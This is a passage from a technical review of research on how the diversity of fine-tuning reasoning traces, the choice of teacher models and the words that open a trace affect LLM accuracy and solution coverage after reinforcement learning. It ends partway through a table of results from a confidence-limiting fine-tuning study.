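In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) ran a much larger set of experiments on whether varied traces prepare a model better for RLVR. They compute a "fingerprint" of each trace using fixed rules instead of a language model, so that comparing millions of traces takes little compute.

A program first splits the trace into steps at blank lines, sentence boundaries and linking words. It then labels each step using the first rule that matches. For puzzles there are 18 labels, such as calculate, check, enumerate and branch. The program then arranges the steps in a tree. An ordinary step continues from the current one, an exploration step opens a branch, a check becomes a leaf attached to the current step, and a backtracking step returns to an earlier point. The fingerprint is a list of 1,373 numbers that describe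 how often each label occurs, which labels follow which, how long the steps are and what shape the tree has. It also includes 64 yes-or-no entries for patterns such as circular reasoning or abandoned approaches.

To build the diverse set, Zhang and colleagues group the fingerprints into clusters and divide the budget among them in proportion to their size. Within each cluster, they repeatedly add the trace farthest from those already chosen. The similar set contains the traces closest to the average fingerprint. Both sets are the same size and come from the same pool of verified traces.

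The main experiment used RLVE, a collection of puzzle generators (called environments) with adjustable difficulty and automatic checkers. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two Olmo 3 7B models on 50,000 traces from 64 environments, then gave both the same 75 steps of GRPO on all 384 environments. On new questions from the 321 environments missing from SFT, the model trained on diverse traces scored 16.9 points higher on pass@8 than the other model. Both models had already trained on those environments during GRPO. The lead also held at difficulty levels above any used in either stage of training.

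With eight attempts per question, the diverse model solved 95.67% of the questions that the similar model solved, missing only 53. It also solved 1,133 that the similar model missed. These figures imply totals of about 2,304 and 1,224 out of 5,682, so the diverse model solved nearly twice as many questions. If it had only exchanged one set of solution routes for another, it should have missed many more of the questions that the similar model solved.

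Other tests had the same direction but often smaller gaps:

- In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets, the diverse model solved 53.6% of boards within 64 attempts and the similar model 31.4%.
- On maths problems from the OMEGA benchmark, pass@64 was 45.4% and 39.4%.
- For one pair of Qwen3-4B models on RLVE, the lead in coverage ranged from 3.4 to 10.4 points across 15 levels of difficulty.

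Some of the variety in all of these experiments could have come from mixing teachers, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the selection on a pool of traces generated only by Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The diverse set still led by 3.39 to 6.17 points at pass@8, averaged over ten maths competitions, with 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000 traces.

### How much of the gain comes from routes

The fingerprint describes the shape of a trace, which is only loosely related to its route. In the problem about the farm with 20 animals and 56 legs, one solver sets up an equation, calculates and checks. Another supposes that all 20 animals are chickens, calculates that 16 legs are missing, gives two each to 8 rabbits, and checks. These different routes could easily get the same labels. The rules also work from the words in the trace, so rewording it can change the labels, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that fingerprint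 distances can reflect wording. In one pair of selections they measured, two solutions to the same problem were about 2.3 times as far apart in the diverse set as in the other, yet both sets used about the same number of reasoning patterns per problem (32 and 31).

The OMEGA fingerprint comes closer to measuring the solution route, because it includes one of 32 strategy labels, such as generating functions, symmetry or brute-force enumeration. The six-point lead on OMEGA is therefore better evidence about routes than the bigger leads on puzzles.

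The comparison also didn't hold the problems entirely constant. Both sets came from one pool, but they didn't have to contain the same problems. In the pair that Zhang and colleagues measured, the similar set had two or more solutions for 10,482 problems, and the diverse set for 5,910. So the diverse set's advantage didn't come from giving several solutions to more problems, but it may have contained more distinct problems.

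The similar set is also a weak baseline, because traces that all come from one dense region represent the full data about as poorly as a subset can. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, found that random selection of fine-tuning examples often matched or beat methods that pick the difficult ones. They attribute this to how well a random subset represents the full data. The more a subset's spread over clusters differed from that of the full data, the lower the accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90.

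A comparison with random selection is therefore more useful to a developer, and it shows much smaller gains. On three public collections of traces, Zhang and colleagues' method beat random selection and up to four other methods in every comparison of average scores, but the relative gains were only 1.2% to 10.8%. A relative gain of 5% would raise a score from 50% to 52.5%. The method's lead in maths over similar sets from the same collections was 4.9 to 18.5 percentage points at an earlier point in reinforcement learning.

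Each model in these comparisons comes from a single training run, so chance could explain some of the smaller gaps, but it seems unlikely to explain the 16.9-point gap.

### Mixed rewards

Zhang and colleagues suggest that diverse traces help because they give reinforcement learning more to learn from. GRPO learns only from problems where some attempts succeed and others fail. Chen and colleagues give the probability of such a mixed result as 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ, where G is the number of attempts and p is the chance that each succeeds. Accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how much a model will learn. Suppose there are two problems and G = 8. A model that succeeds 20% of the time on both gets a mixed result 83% of the time. A model that succeeds 40% of the time on one problem and never on the other also has 20% accuracy, but it gets mixed results 98% of the time on the first problem and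 never on the second, for an average of 49%.

To check this, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 100,000 diverse or similar traces and sampled eight attempts at each of 64 maths problems before any reinforcement learning. The diverse model had mixed results on 35 problems (54.7%), the similar model on 30 (46.9%) and the original model, before SFT, on 33 (51.6%). The diverse model was slightly less accurate than the similar one, and the five-problem difference between them is weak evidence. The two models from the main RLVE experiment also differed in the expected direction before reinforcement learning, with more mixed results and fewer total failures for the diverse one.

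Zhang and colleagues haven't measured whether a wider range of routes leads to a higher chance of success on problems the model used to fail. They propose counting the distinct fingerprints among a model's attempts before and after reinforcement learning, and filtering the reinforcement learning data so that both models get the same number of mixed results. If the diverse model's lead then disappeared, the mixed results would be the likely cause of that lead.

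In many of their tests, the lead grows with the number of attempts. Their account predicts this, but it would also happen with any model that is somewhat better at hard problems, even if the models did not differ in their routes. For example, if one model solves a problem with probability 0.02 and another with probability 0.05, their pass@k differs by 3 percentage points with one attempt, 19 with eight and 33 with thirty, then by only about 2 with 200.

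### One teacher or several

Taking traces from more teachers is a cruder way to get variety. In another set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues fixed the number of puzzle traces and varied how many teacher models wrote them. After reinforcement learning on a separate collection of puzzles, Qwen3-4B's pass@64 was about 18 points higher with twelve teachers than with one. Expanding the SFT puzzles from 16 environments to 399 added at most 6.4 points, and less than half a point with twelve teachers.

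In a stricter comparison, Qwen3-1.7B trained on twelve solutions to every problem, either one from each of twelve teachers or all twelve from the same teacher. It solved 35.2% of 125 test puzzles within 64 attempts when the solutions came from twelve teachers and 28.0% when they came from one, a difference of nine puzzles. With reinforcement learning and no SFT, it solved 12.8%.

In maths, using more teachers doesn't seem to have restored lost solution routes. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3-4B models on puzzle traces from the 16 environments, one with traces from a single teacher and the other with traces from twelve, then gave both reinforcement learning on maths. On MATH-500, the one-teacher model scored 34.1% at pass@1 and 81% at pass@64, while the twelve-teacher model scored 65.1% and 83%. The extra teachers greatly improved single attempts but barely changed coverage, which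 is nearly the opposite of what Li, Yang and colleagues found when they varied the solutions to each question.

More teachers weren't always better, either. In a series of experiments with one to five teachers and reinforcement learning on other puzzles, average pass@1 on maths benchmarks was 30.4% with two teachers and 21.5% with five. On one benchmark, pass@64 was 1.8 points lower with three teachers than with one, and 3.3 points lower with four.

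A likely reason is that each added teacher changes the quality of the traces as well as their variety. Zhang and colleagues always added the teachers in the same order, so the effect of having two teachers can't be separated from the effect of that particular second teacher. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 teachers solve the same 5,000 maths problems and fine-tuned five students on each teacher's traces separately. Qwen3-4B's average score ranged from 40.2% to 61.9% depending on the teacher. Two of the best teachers for small students were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the second and third teachers on Zhang and colleagues' list.

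### A disagreement about two teachers

*On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (Li, Xi and colleagues, 2026) conflicts with Yang, Lai and colleagues' results on the value of two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Li, Xi and colleagues had both teachers solve the same set of about 500,000 maths problems, kept only the traces with correct answers, and fine-tuned four students on each teacher's traces. The table compares the two studies. They used different benchmarks, so only scores in the same row are directly comparable.

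| Problems in training | Student | DeepSeek-R1 traces | gpt-oss-120b traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| About 500,000 | Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| About 500,000 | Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |
| About 500,000 | Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| 5,000 | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.1% | 15.2% |
| 5,000 | Qwen2.5-3B | 29.6% | 22.9% |
| 5,000 | Qwen2.5-7B | 47.3% | 40.7% |
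| 5,000 | Qwen3-4B | 55.8% | 47.9% |
| 5,000 | Qwen3-14B | 77.1% | 66.7% |

DeepSeek-R1 was the better teacher for every student in the small study but the worse one for every student in the large study. Both studies included Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so the choice of students can't fully explain the difference.

The studies do agree that gpt-oss traces are harder for students to predict. In the large study, the training loss settled at around 0.6 on gpt-oss traces and 0.2 to 0.3 on DeepSeek-R1 traces. Li, Xi and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the larger share of routine tokens in DeepSeek-R1 traces, which the student predicts almost perfectly and which lower the average loss. The hardest tokens to predict are words that set the direction of the reasoning, such as "perhaps" or "thus", and their average loss after training was similar for the two teachers (1.53 and 1.78).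 A lower overall loss therefore didn't mean that the student had learned to predict these words better.

Yang, Lai and colleagues propose a measure of how well a trace suits a student before training. They divide the sum of the tokens' ranks by the sum of their surprisals. A token's surprisal is −ln p, where p is the probability the student gives it, and its rank is its position among all possible next tokens, ordered from most to least probable. A low ratio is better because it means the student gives the tokens low probabilities but still ranks them near the top. A token with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6, so its ratio is 0.65 if it ranks third and 8.7 if it ranks fortieth. Across the 11 teachers, the rank correlation between this measure and the student's later performance averaged 0.86 in absolute value. With Qwen2.5-7B as the student, the ratio was 3.00 for traces from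 DeepSeek-R1 and 3.83 for traces from gpt-oss-20b, a smaller version of gpt-oss-120b.

The most plausible explanation for the conflict is the amount of data. A style that is unfamiliar to the student may take many examples to learn, and 5,000 may be too few. The scores for Llama-3.1-8B fit this. With gpt-oss traces, its average was 15.2% in the small study and 63.3% in the large study on the three benchmarks they share. With DeepSeek-R1 traces, it was 28.1% and 41.5%. (The small study's averages include a fourth benchmark, so this comparison is rough.)

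Training on each teacher's solutions to the same 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 problems would show whether the ranking reverses with data size. Li, Xi and colleagues varied only the number of training steps, from 1,500 to 4,500, and gpt-oss stayed ahead throughout. If data size is the explanation, the fit between teacher and student matters most when data are scarce, and the quality of the reasoning matters more once the student has learned the style.

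### Wandering within a trace

Li, Xi and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-R1's worse results as a teacher in their study to how often its traces moved to a new idea instead of developing the current one. They had a language model label each step in the traces. It labeled 33.3% of DeepSeek-R1's steps as proposing a new idea and 62.0% as developing the current one, compared with 22.5% and 74.6% for gpt-oss. When a DeepSeek-R1 step proposed an idea, the next step also proposed a new one 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss. Students trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces learned to switch ideas in the same way, and some returned to dead ends they had already tried.

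If many of those proposals don't contribute to the solution, removing some steps from the traces should do little harm. Li, Xi and colleagues deleted a random 10% of steps from every trace and trained the students again. Students of DeepSeek-R1 lost little accuracy and improved on some benchmarks, while students of gpt-oss lost more.

They also removed the DeepSeek-R1 traces with the largest share of steps containing words such as "perhaps", "another" or "alternatively". Training on the half with the lowest share raised Qwen3-8B's average from 57.4% to 59.6%, and training on the half with the highest share lowered it to 56.2%. Qwen2.5-7B gained up to 3.6 points. Removing the longest 20% of traces instead lowered the averages by 2.9 to 6.5 points, so the gains didn't come from using shorter traces.

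These gains are smaller than the gap between the teachers. For Qwen3-8B, filtering recovered 2.2 of the 5.3 points. Removing a trace also removed its problem from the training set, so the filtered sets differ in problems as well as in style. It would be cleaner to sample several DeepSeek-R1 traces for each problem and keep the most direct one.

None of this shows that using different routes in different traces is harmful. On the farm problem, one direct algebraic trace and one direct program would give a training set two routes without any wandering. If every trace instead started with algebra, switched to trial and error, mentioned a program and then returned to algebra, the set would have a lot of wandering but no variety between traces. Li, Xi and colleagues used one trace per problem from one teacher at a time, so they didn't test variety between traces. They also measured only average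 accuracy, and a student that jumps between ideas might fail more often on a single attempt but still solve more problems when given 64 attempts at each.

Wandering may even add to the original fault. Each unexplained "alternatively" is another branch point where the trace gives no reason for its choice, so a student can learn how often to switch without learning when switching makes sense. This is consistent with the graph experiment of Nguyen and colleagues, in which writing out the search protected coverage. That search led to the right branch, whereas a series of proposals that the trace never works out does not.

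Zhang and colleagues' fingerprint combines the two kinds of variety. It counts exploration and backtracking within each trace, then selects for differences between traces, so some of the selected traces may be unusual mainly because they wander. Removing the wandering traces first and then selecting for different routes might work better, but neither study tested this.

### Steering the teacher to standard routes

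A developer can instead ask the teacher for more uniform solutions. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Rationale Distillation via Reasoning Space Compression*, argue that students learn more slowly when similar problems come with differently structured solutions. Their method, D-RPC, has the teacher (GPT-5.1) solve 5% of the training questions and stores the resulting routes in a bank, each as a short list of named steps. For every training question, the method retrieves the most relevant routes and asks the teacher to follow one, or to adjust one if none fits. If the teacher finds a new route that leads to a correct answer, the method can add it to the bank later.

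Two of their questions ask how far a driver gets in 4 hours after covering 60 miles in 1.5 hours, and how many widgets a factory makes in 8 hours if it makes 150 in 5 hours. With the bank, the teacher uses "ComputeUnitRate, MultiplyByCount" for both. Without it, the teacher uses "FindSpeed, MultiplyDistance" for the first and "SetUpProportion, CrossMultiply" for the second.

Across five maths, science and common-sense benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 73.75% accuracy with the method, compared with 69.68% when the teacher chose its steps freely. For Qwen3 1.7B, the averages were 73.24% and 66.98%. But the two conditions also differed in prompt and output format. Yang, Wang and colleagues ran controls that kept the D-RPC prompt and format and changed only the routes on offer. The table gives results on AQUA, a set of multiple-choice maths questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

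| Routes offered to the teacher | Distinct step lists in MATH traces | AQUA, Llama | AQUA, Qwen | MATH, Llama | MATH, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with a simpler format | Not reported | 60.39% | 62.99% | 41.68% | 48.09% |
| None, with the D-RPC format | 5,210 | 66.54% | 72.24% | 48.89% | 60.07% |
| Random routes from the bank | 2,541 | 65.75% | 73.90% | 48.89% | 60.05% |
| Best-matching routes (D-RPC) | 868 | 67.52% | 74.76% | 48.76% | 59.72% |

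On MATH, students did just as well when the teacher had no routes to follow, even though its traces then contained six times as many distinct step lists. The whole gain of 7 to 12 points over the simpler format must therefore come from the prompt and the format. On AQUA, the matching routes account for at most 1.0 point of the 7.1-point gain for Llama and 2.5 points of the 11.8-point gain for Qwen. A difference of 2.5 points is about six of the 254 test questions.

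The count of step lists also overstates how many routes there were, because some lists describe the same route with different names, such as "FindSpeed, MultiplyDistance" and "ComputeUnitRate, MultiplyByCount". The bank standardises vocabulary as well as method, and neither kind of standardisation seems to have mattered much on MATH.

Yang, Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer a bank of moderate size. If the bank contains K routes, the uncertainty about the route for a given problem is at most log K, so a small bank makes the traces more predictable, but if it is too small, some problems have no suitable route. On grade-school maths, accuracy was highest with 75 routes (84.34%), compared with 83.19% for 49 and 82.91% for 145. These differences are only slightly larger than the variation between repeated runs.

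The method keeps traces with wrong answers. These make up about a quarter of the MATH set, but removing them changed MATH scores by less than one point. All the scores are for single answers, so they don't show whether uniform routes reduce coverage.

### A consistent rule or several routes per problem

Selecting solutions by a consistent rule and training on several routes per problem can both remedy arbitrary choices, because both remove the advantage of using a spurious cue. If the rule is learnable, learning it lowers the loss on new problems as well as on the training data. If each problem has two routes and the training data always includes both, a cue does not help predict the first choice between them.

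But the resulting models behave differently. In the idealised example from the theory, only route A works on 20% of test problems, only route B works on another 20%, and both work on the rest. If the rule is "always use route A", the model solves 80% of the problems however many attempts it gets. A model that follows a meaningless cue does the same, so consistency alone gives no advantage here.

A better rule chooses the route according to which one works on the problem. If only one route works on 40% of problems, and the rule picks it on 90% of those, the model solves 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 96% of all problems at every k. A model that takes each route half the time solves 80% on the first attempt but passes 96% by the fourth. A good rule is therefore better when the model gets only a few attempts, while training on several routes is better when it gets many or when nobody knows a good rule.

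The evidence loosely fits this picture. Daimi's Sudoku networks did much better when a fixed solver chose the training answers, and better still when training could use any correct answer. Zhang and colleagues' similar set is close to a constant rule, "write the typical trace", and produced much lower coverage than the diverse set, although its narrow selection of data may be partly responsible. Yang, Wang and colleagues made routes more uniform and saw almost no effect on accuracy beyond the effect of the format. None of these language-model studies used the same problems to compare training on a route chosen by coin toss, a route chosen by a learnable rule, and both routes, measuring pass@1 and pass@k at large k in each case.

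A developer can also combine the two remedies by using a rule to select routes, then including all the selected routes in the training set. If only one route works, the training set would contain that route and the search that finds it, and if several work, it would contain a separate, direct trace for each.

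## What released models show

In the previous comparisons, researchers chose the traces and fine-tuned the models themselves. Developers train released models on much larger mixtures of data, which outsiders usually can't vary. But outsiders can change how a released model's trace begins, or compare the checkpoints that some developers publish from successive stages of training.

### Switching style with one word

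In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released several small "distilled" models, which it had fine-tuned on the output of two larger "teacher" models. Nguyen and colleagues describe one teacher, DeepSeek-R1, as writing traces that revisit earlier steps with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check", and the other, DeepSeek-V3, as writing traces that move straight from step to step. The mixture resembles the combined dataset of words and code, because a trace's style depends on which teacher wrote it.

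Nguyen and colleagues tested three of these models on problems from four maths benchmarks, forcing each trace to begin with a particular word and letting the model write the rest. "Okay" and "Alright" consistently led to self-checking, while "To" led to a direct solution. The opening word changed accuracy by up to 20% and trace length by a factor of up to 5.8. The self-checking traces were longer and usually more accurate.

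*Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the same pattern in traces where the model generated its own first word. The 100 shortest responses, averaging about 260 tokens, tended to start with "To" or "First", and the 100 longest, averaging about 24,400, with "Okay" or "Alright". When forced to start with the openings of the short responses, a 7-billion-parameter model kept only 60% of its original accuracy on demanding tasks, and a 32-billion-parameter model kept 68%.

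A direct trace and a self-checking one can use the same algebra, so style is distinct from route. Style is still a branch point, because a trace can reasonably begin in either style and doesn't include its author's reason for choosing one.

### Overthinking and underthinking

Ideally, a model would check its work on tricky questions and answer simple ones directly. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether models do this, using two kinds of question on which the distilled models tend to do the opposite.

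The first kind is addition in base 7, where the digits run from 0 to 6. The models mostly wrote direct solutions by default, and forcing an opening associated with self-checking, such as "Okay", raised accuracy by up to 60%. In one example, the 8-billion-parameter model had to add 66 and 50. It began with "First" and correctly found that 6 + 5 in the second column leaves 4 and carries 1, but then left out the 4 and answered 116. When its trace had to start with "Okay", it answered 146, then converted both numbers to base 10 and confirmed that 48 + 35 = 83.

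The second kind asks for a country's capital. By default, the models' traces were closer to long deliberation here, but the models did better with short, direct traces. Asked for the capital of Greece, the smallest model answered Athens when its trace began with "The". When the trace began with "Okay", the model named Athens early but rejected it after several paragraphs of reasoning and answered Thessaloniki.

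Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the choice of style is associated with irrelevant features of wording rather than the structure of the problem. Their results show that the default style is often wrong for the question. But the two kinds of question differ in subject, length and format, so we can't tell from the comparison which feature the models respond to. The base-7 prompt also included an instruction to think step by step, which may encourage a direct, numbered solution.

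### From problem to word, and from word to style

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, separate two quantities that the opening-word tests can easily blur. For a problem x, the probability of an opening c followed by a continuation y is

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

The first factor is how likely the model is to choose the opening for this problem, and the second is how it continues from there. Forcing the first word reveals only the second. The claim about spurious cues concerns the first factor, as it describes which features of a problem make the model choose one style over another.

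Wang and colleagues have direct evidence that the training data are responsible for the second factor. They studied Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers publish the training data and intermediate checkpoints. When they forced the 7-billion-parameter base model to begin its answers with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%. A version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. In the model's mid-training data, a curated set used between general pretraining and fine-tuning, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces begin with "Okay".

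Wang and colleagues then replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and repeated the training. With "Chicken" as the forced opening, accuracy rose from 2.4% to 37.2%, close to the retrained model's 38.3% with "Okay". "Okay" had kept its effect, probably because the model had learned the association before mid-training. In another version of the data, they also put "Okay," at the start of short exam-style questions. After that training, a forced "Okay" made the model write a new question instead of solving the one it was given, and accuracy fell to 0.2%.

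So an arbitrary word can trigger a style of reasoning just by appearing with it in the training data. The experiment doesn't show why a model starts with "Okay" on one problem and "To" on another. To find out, one could reword problems without changing their mathematics and record how the probability of each opening changes, much as Nguyen and colleagues did when they reordered the equations in their graph problems.

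Reinforcement learning seems to have made the "Okay" opening more common across problems, raising its average probability on MATH-500 from 0.14 to 0.65. That would make attempts more alike even without a cue that varies from problem to problem. The effect also depends on the model, and Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Why the first word keeps its influence

The first word of a trace might matter only because it changes the text that follows it. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Opening* on the same three distilled models. They changed only the first word of existing traces, kept the next 199 tokens the same and let the model continue.

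The first word still had a large effect. On MATH-500, changing the smallest model's first word from "To" or "First" to "Okay" increased the average remaining length from 266 to 2,260 tokens and accuracy from 62.8% to 70.9%. Changing "Okay" or "Alright" to "To" reduced the remaining length from 3,343 to 1,968 tokens and accuracy from 78.5% to 76.4%. The effect was weaker on programming tasks, where switching to a short opening reduced the remaining length by only 5% to 13%.

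Liu, Yan and colleagues then compared the model's next-token probabilities under different first words while holding the rest of the text fixed. A tenth of the positions in a trace accounted for roughly 69% to 82% of the total difference. When they blocked attention from the most sensitive positions to the first word, the gap in length between "First" and "Okay" traces shrank by 51% to 96%.

The first word therefore works somewhat like a source label that the model generates and then conditions on. If most training traces that begin with "Okay" later include checking steps, using the word this way improves prediction. One early choice can also affect many later branch points, so repeated attempts that share an opening may resemble each other in later steps too.

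### Three training lines from one base model

The opening-word tests change a finished model's output, but they don't measure how much variety it lost in training. Karouzos and colleagues measured this in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, which come in three lines that start from the same base model:

- The Think line begins with SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Next comes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, and then reinforcement learning.
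- The Instruct line has the same three stages, but its SFT data come from more sources and leave out the reasoning traces.
- The RL-Zero line goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The study covers 13 models and 15 tasks, from maths and programming to summaries, stories and contested political questions. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt and scored their diversity in four ways. The first score measures variety of wording, and the second uses embeddings to measure the average distance in meaning between responses. The third uses a model to check whether responses imply or contradict one another. The fourth uses the same embeddings as the second to estimate the effective number of different responses, from 1 if all are identical to 16 if they are unrelated.

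The table gives the change in that distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (two teachers) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (several sources) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the larger SFT loss in the Think line to its narrow set of teachers. However, the two lines don't compare two ways of fine-tuning the same model, because the Instruct line's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. That Think model had kept 38% of the base model's diversity, and the second round of SFT raised this to 62%, which suggests that further fine-tuning can reverse part of the loss.

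The two SFT datasets also differ in more than the number of sources. For instance, the Instruct data include examples of calling external functions and contain final answers without reasoning. Any of these differences could have contributed. Karouzos and colleagues also state that the loss was not larger in the Think line on every task. The Instruct model had lost more by the end of SFT on two of the 15 tasks, a test of following precise instructions and a collection of real user requests. Fine-tuning the base model twice on the same prompts, once with responses from two teachers and once with responses from many, would better isolate the effect of the number of sources.

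The 93% retained by RL-Zero needs similar caution, because most of these models also changed little in accuracy. On GSM8K they got between 50% and 61% of questions right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. One exception, a variant trained for longer on programming, raised first-attempt accuracy on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, from under 20% to 66.5%. Its 16 responses were still about as varied as the base model's. So reinforcement learning can improve a model a great deal without reducing the overall variety of its output, though some of that variety came from wrong programs.

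### Fewer mistakes or fewer kinds of correct answer

To separate real narrowing from the loss of varied mistakes, Karouzos and colleagues compared the average distance among all responses (A) with the distance among correct ones only (C). The share of the loss that remains among correct answers is

(C before − C after) / (A before − A after)

For the final Think model on GSM8K, A fell from 0.172 to 0.051 and C from 0.135 to 0.050. The share is therefore 0.085/0.121, or about 70%. Karouzos and colleagues report somewhat lower shares for maths overall, between 57% and 64%. They put the share at 83% for following precise instructions, 38% for one set of programming tasks and less than 10% for HumanEval. The HumanEval figure is the least certain, because the base model wrote few correct programs to compare. (Their tables disagree about how few, with an accuracy of 1.6% in one and 18% in another.)

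The correct answers also come from different problems for each model. A problem counts only if the model solved it at least twice in 16 attempts, so the base model's score depends more on easy problems. If harder problems have more varied solutions, these figures understate the narrowing on maths.

Even so, models with less varied output rarely solved fewer problems. The table shows the average distance and pass@16 for the base model and the final Think and Instruct models.

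| Benchmark | Distance: base | Distance: Think | Distance: Instruct | Pass@16: base | Pass@16: Think | Pass@16: Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 | 0.062 | 0.057 | 75.6% | 78.8% | 81.2% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 | 0.122 | 0.101 | 50.3% | 59.7% | 63.3% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 | 0.089 | 0.069 | 54.0% | 58.0% | 53.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.353 | 0.075 | 0.115 | 28.5% | 19.3% | 19.6% |

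Pass@16 rose on both sets of maths problems, although the responses became much more alike. It fell clearly only on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, so more attempts don't help a model that repeats the misconception. Some of the gain in maths may come from familiarity with the tests, since 10% to 15% of their text also appears in the SFT data for the Think line. Sixteen attempts is also few for measuring coverage, and a loss could still appear at 64 or 256.

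Voting, which takes the most common answer among several attempts, helped the final Think model less than the base model. With 16 attempts, it raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but the Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Most of this difference arises because the Think model had little room to improve. Algebra allows a fairer comparison, because one RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning switched off were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

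### Switching off the written reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues used that last version of the Think model to test whether written reasoning itself makes answers more alike. Think models write their reasoning in a marked block before the answer. The researchers supplied an empty block, so that the model went straight to its answer, and measured diversity again. If writing out the reasoning causes the narrowing, answers should be more varied without it.

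| Task | Base | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.052 |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 | 0.122 | 0.089 |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.117 | 0.060 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| Summaries of BBC articles | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

The model's answers on maths and programming did not become more varied, even though it made many more mistakes. First-attempt accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on geometry. This supports Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that the narrowing is in the model's weights, not its output format.

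They also state that switching off reasoning never restores diversity, but their figures for summaries contradict this. Switching it off raised the distance by at least 80% on all three summarisation tasks, and on Reddit posts brought it close to the base model's. The summaries also got worse. On Reddit posts, for example, an automatic judge preferred them to a human-written reference 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2%.

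The two-teacher SFT data always included reasoning, so the test's empty reasoning block may also change the model's behaviour in other ways. In the board games that Sha and colleagues studied, by contrast, switching on reasoning made a released model's moves less varied. The results don't necessarily conflict, because a move is a single choice, while the distance between written answers depends on everything in them.

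### From answers to routes

Karouzos and colleagues scored only the final answers. If a Think model tried algebra in one attempt and a systematic search in another, then wrote up both in the same polished form, the scores would not reflect most of the difference. Conversely, a base model's answers may differ in layout and length while all following the same route, so part of the measured loss of diversity could come from a more uniform style.

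Embeddings would be an imperfect way to tell approaches apart even if they included the reasoning. Lee and colleagues found that correct solutions to the same maths problem typically share about 61% of their words. The more the solutions had in common, the worse standard measures were at distinguishing different approaches.

The Olmo results also don't test for spurious cues. Models fine-tuned on the work of two similar teachers should produce similar answers because they imitate their data well. A model relying on a cue would use different routes for different groups of questions, as in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with words and code. The published Olmo scores compare only responses to the same prompt, so they can't distinguish this pattern from a general preference for one route.

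The routes of more recent models have been measured directly, but only when the models were asked to list them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues asked four frontier models for several strategies per competition problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 184 distinct valid strategies in total, DeepSeek-V3.2 152, GPT-5.4 151 and Claude Opus 4.6 110. The human reference set had 217. Together, the models found 50 valid strategies that weren't in that set. Repeating the request helped less each time. On a subset of 20 problems, the best model had found 39 of the 55 human strategies after three runs.

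When a model lists several strategies, the earlier ones are in its context and it can avoid repeating them, so the list isn't a set of independent attempts. A model might list three routes on request and still take the same one in 64 ordinary attempts. The study also has no base models for comparison, so it can't show whether fine-tuning removed the missing strategies or the models never had them.

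Lee and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, using a language model to group correct solutions by approach. The result for a 7-billion-parameter model was similar to that for the smaller one. The average number of approaches fell from 1.96 to 1.76, while pass@32 rose from 66.5% to 71.7%. The same method would work on the published Olmo checkpoints before and after SFT, as long as the comparison included the reasoning text.

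## Training methods that keep alternative routes available

A developer who wants a fine-tuned model to keep several routes can change the loss, the training data or the text that comes before each trace. These changes also help test whether unexplained route choices in the training data cause the loss of diversity. If they do, showing several routes for one problem or labelling the route should help; otherwise, these changes should help much less. Limiting the model's confidence should help whether or not it has learned a spurious cue.

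### Limiting confidence in the loss

In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset and tested it on 500 others. The model learned to give the final answer without writing out its reasoning.

| Epoch | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
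| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
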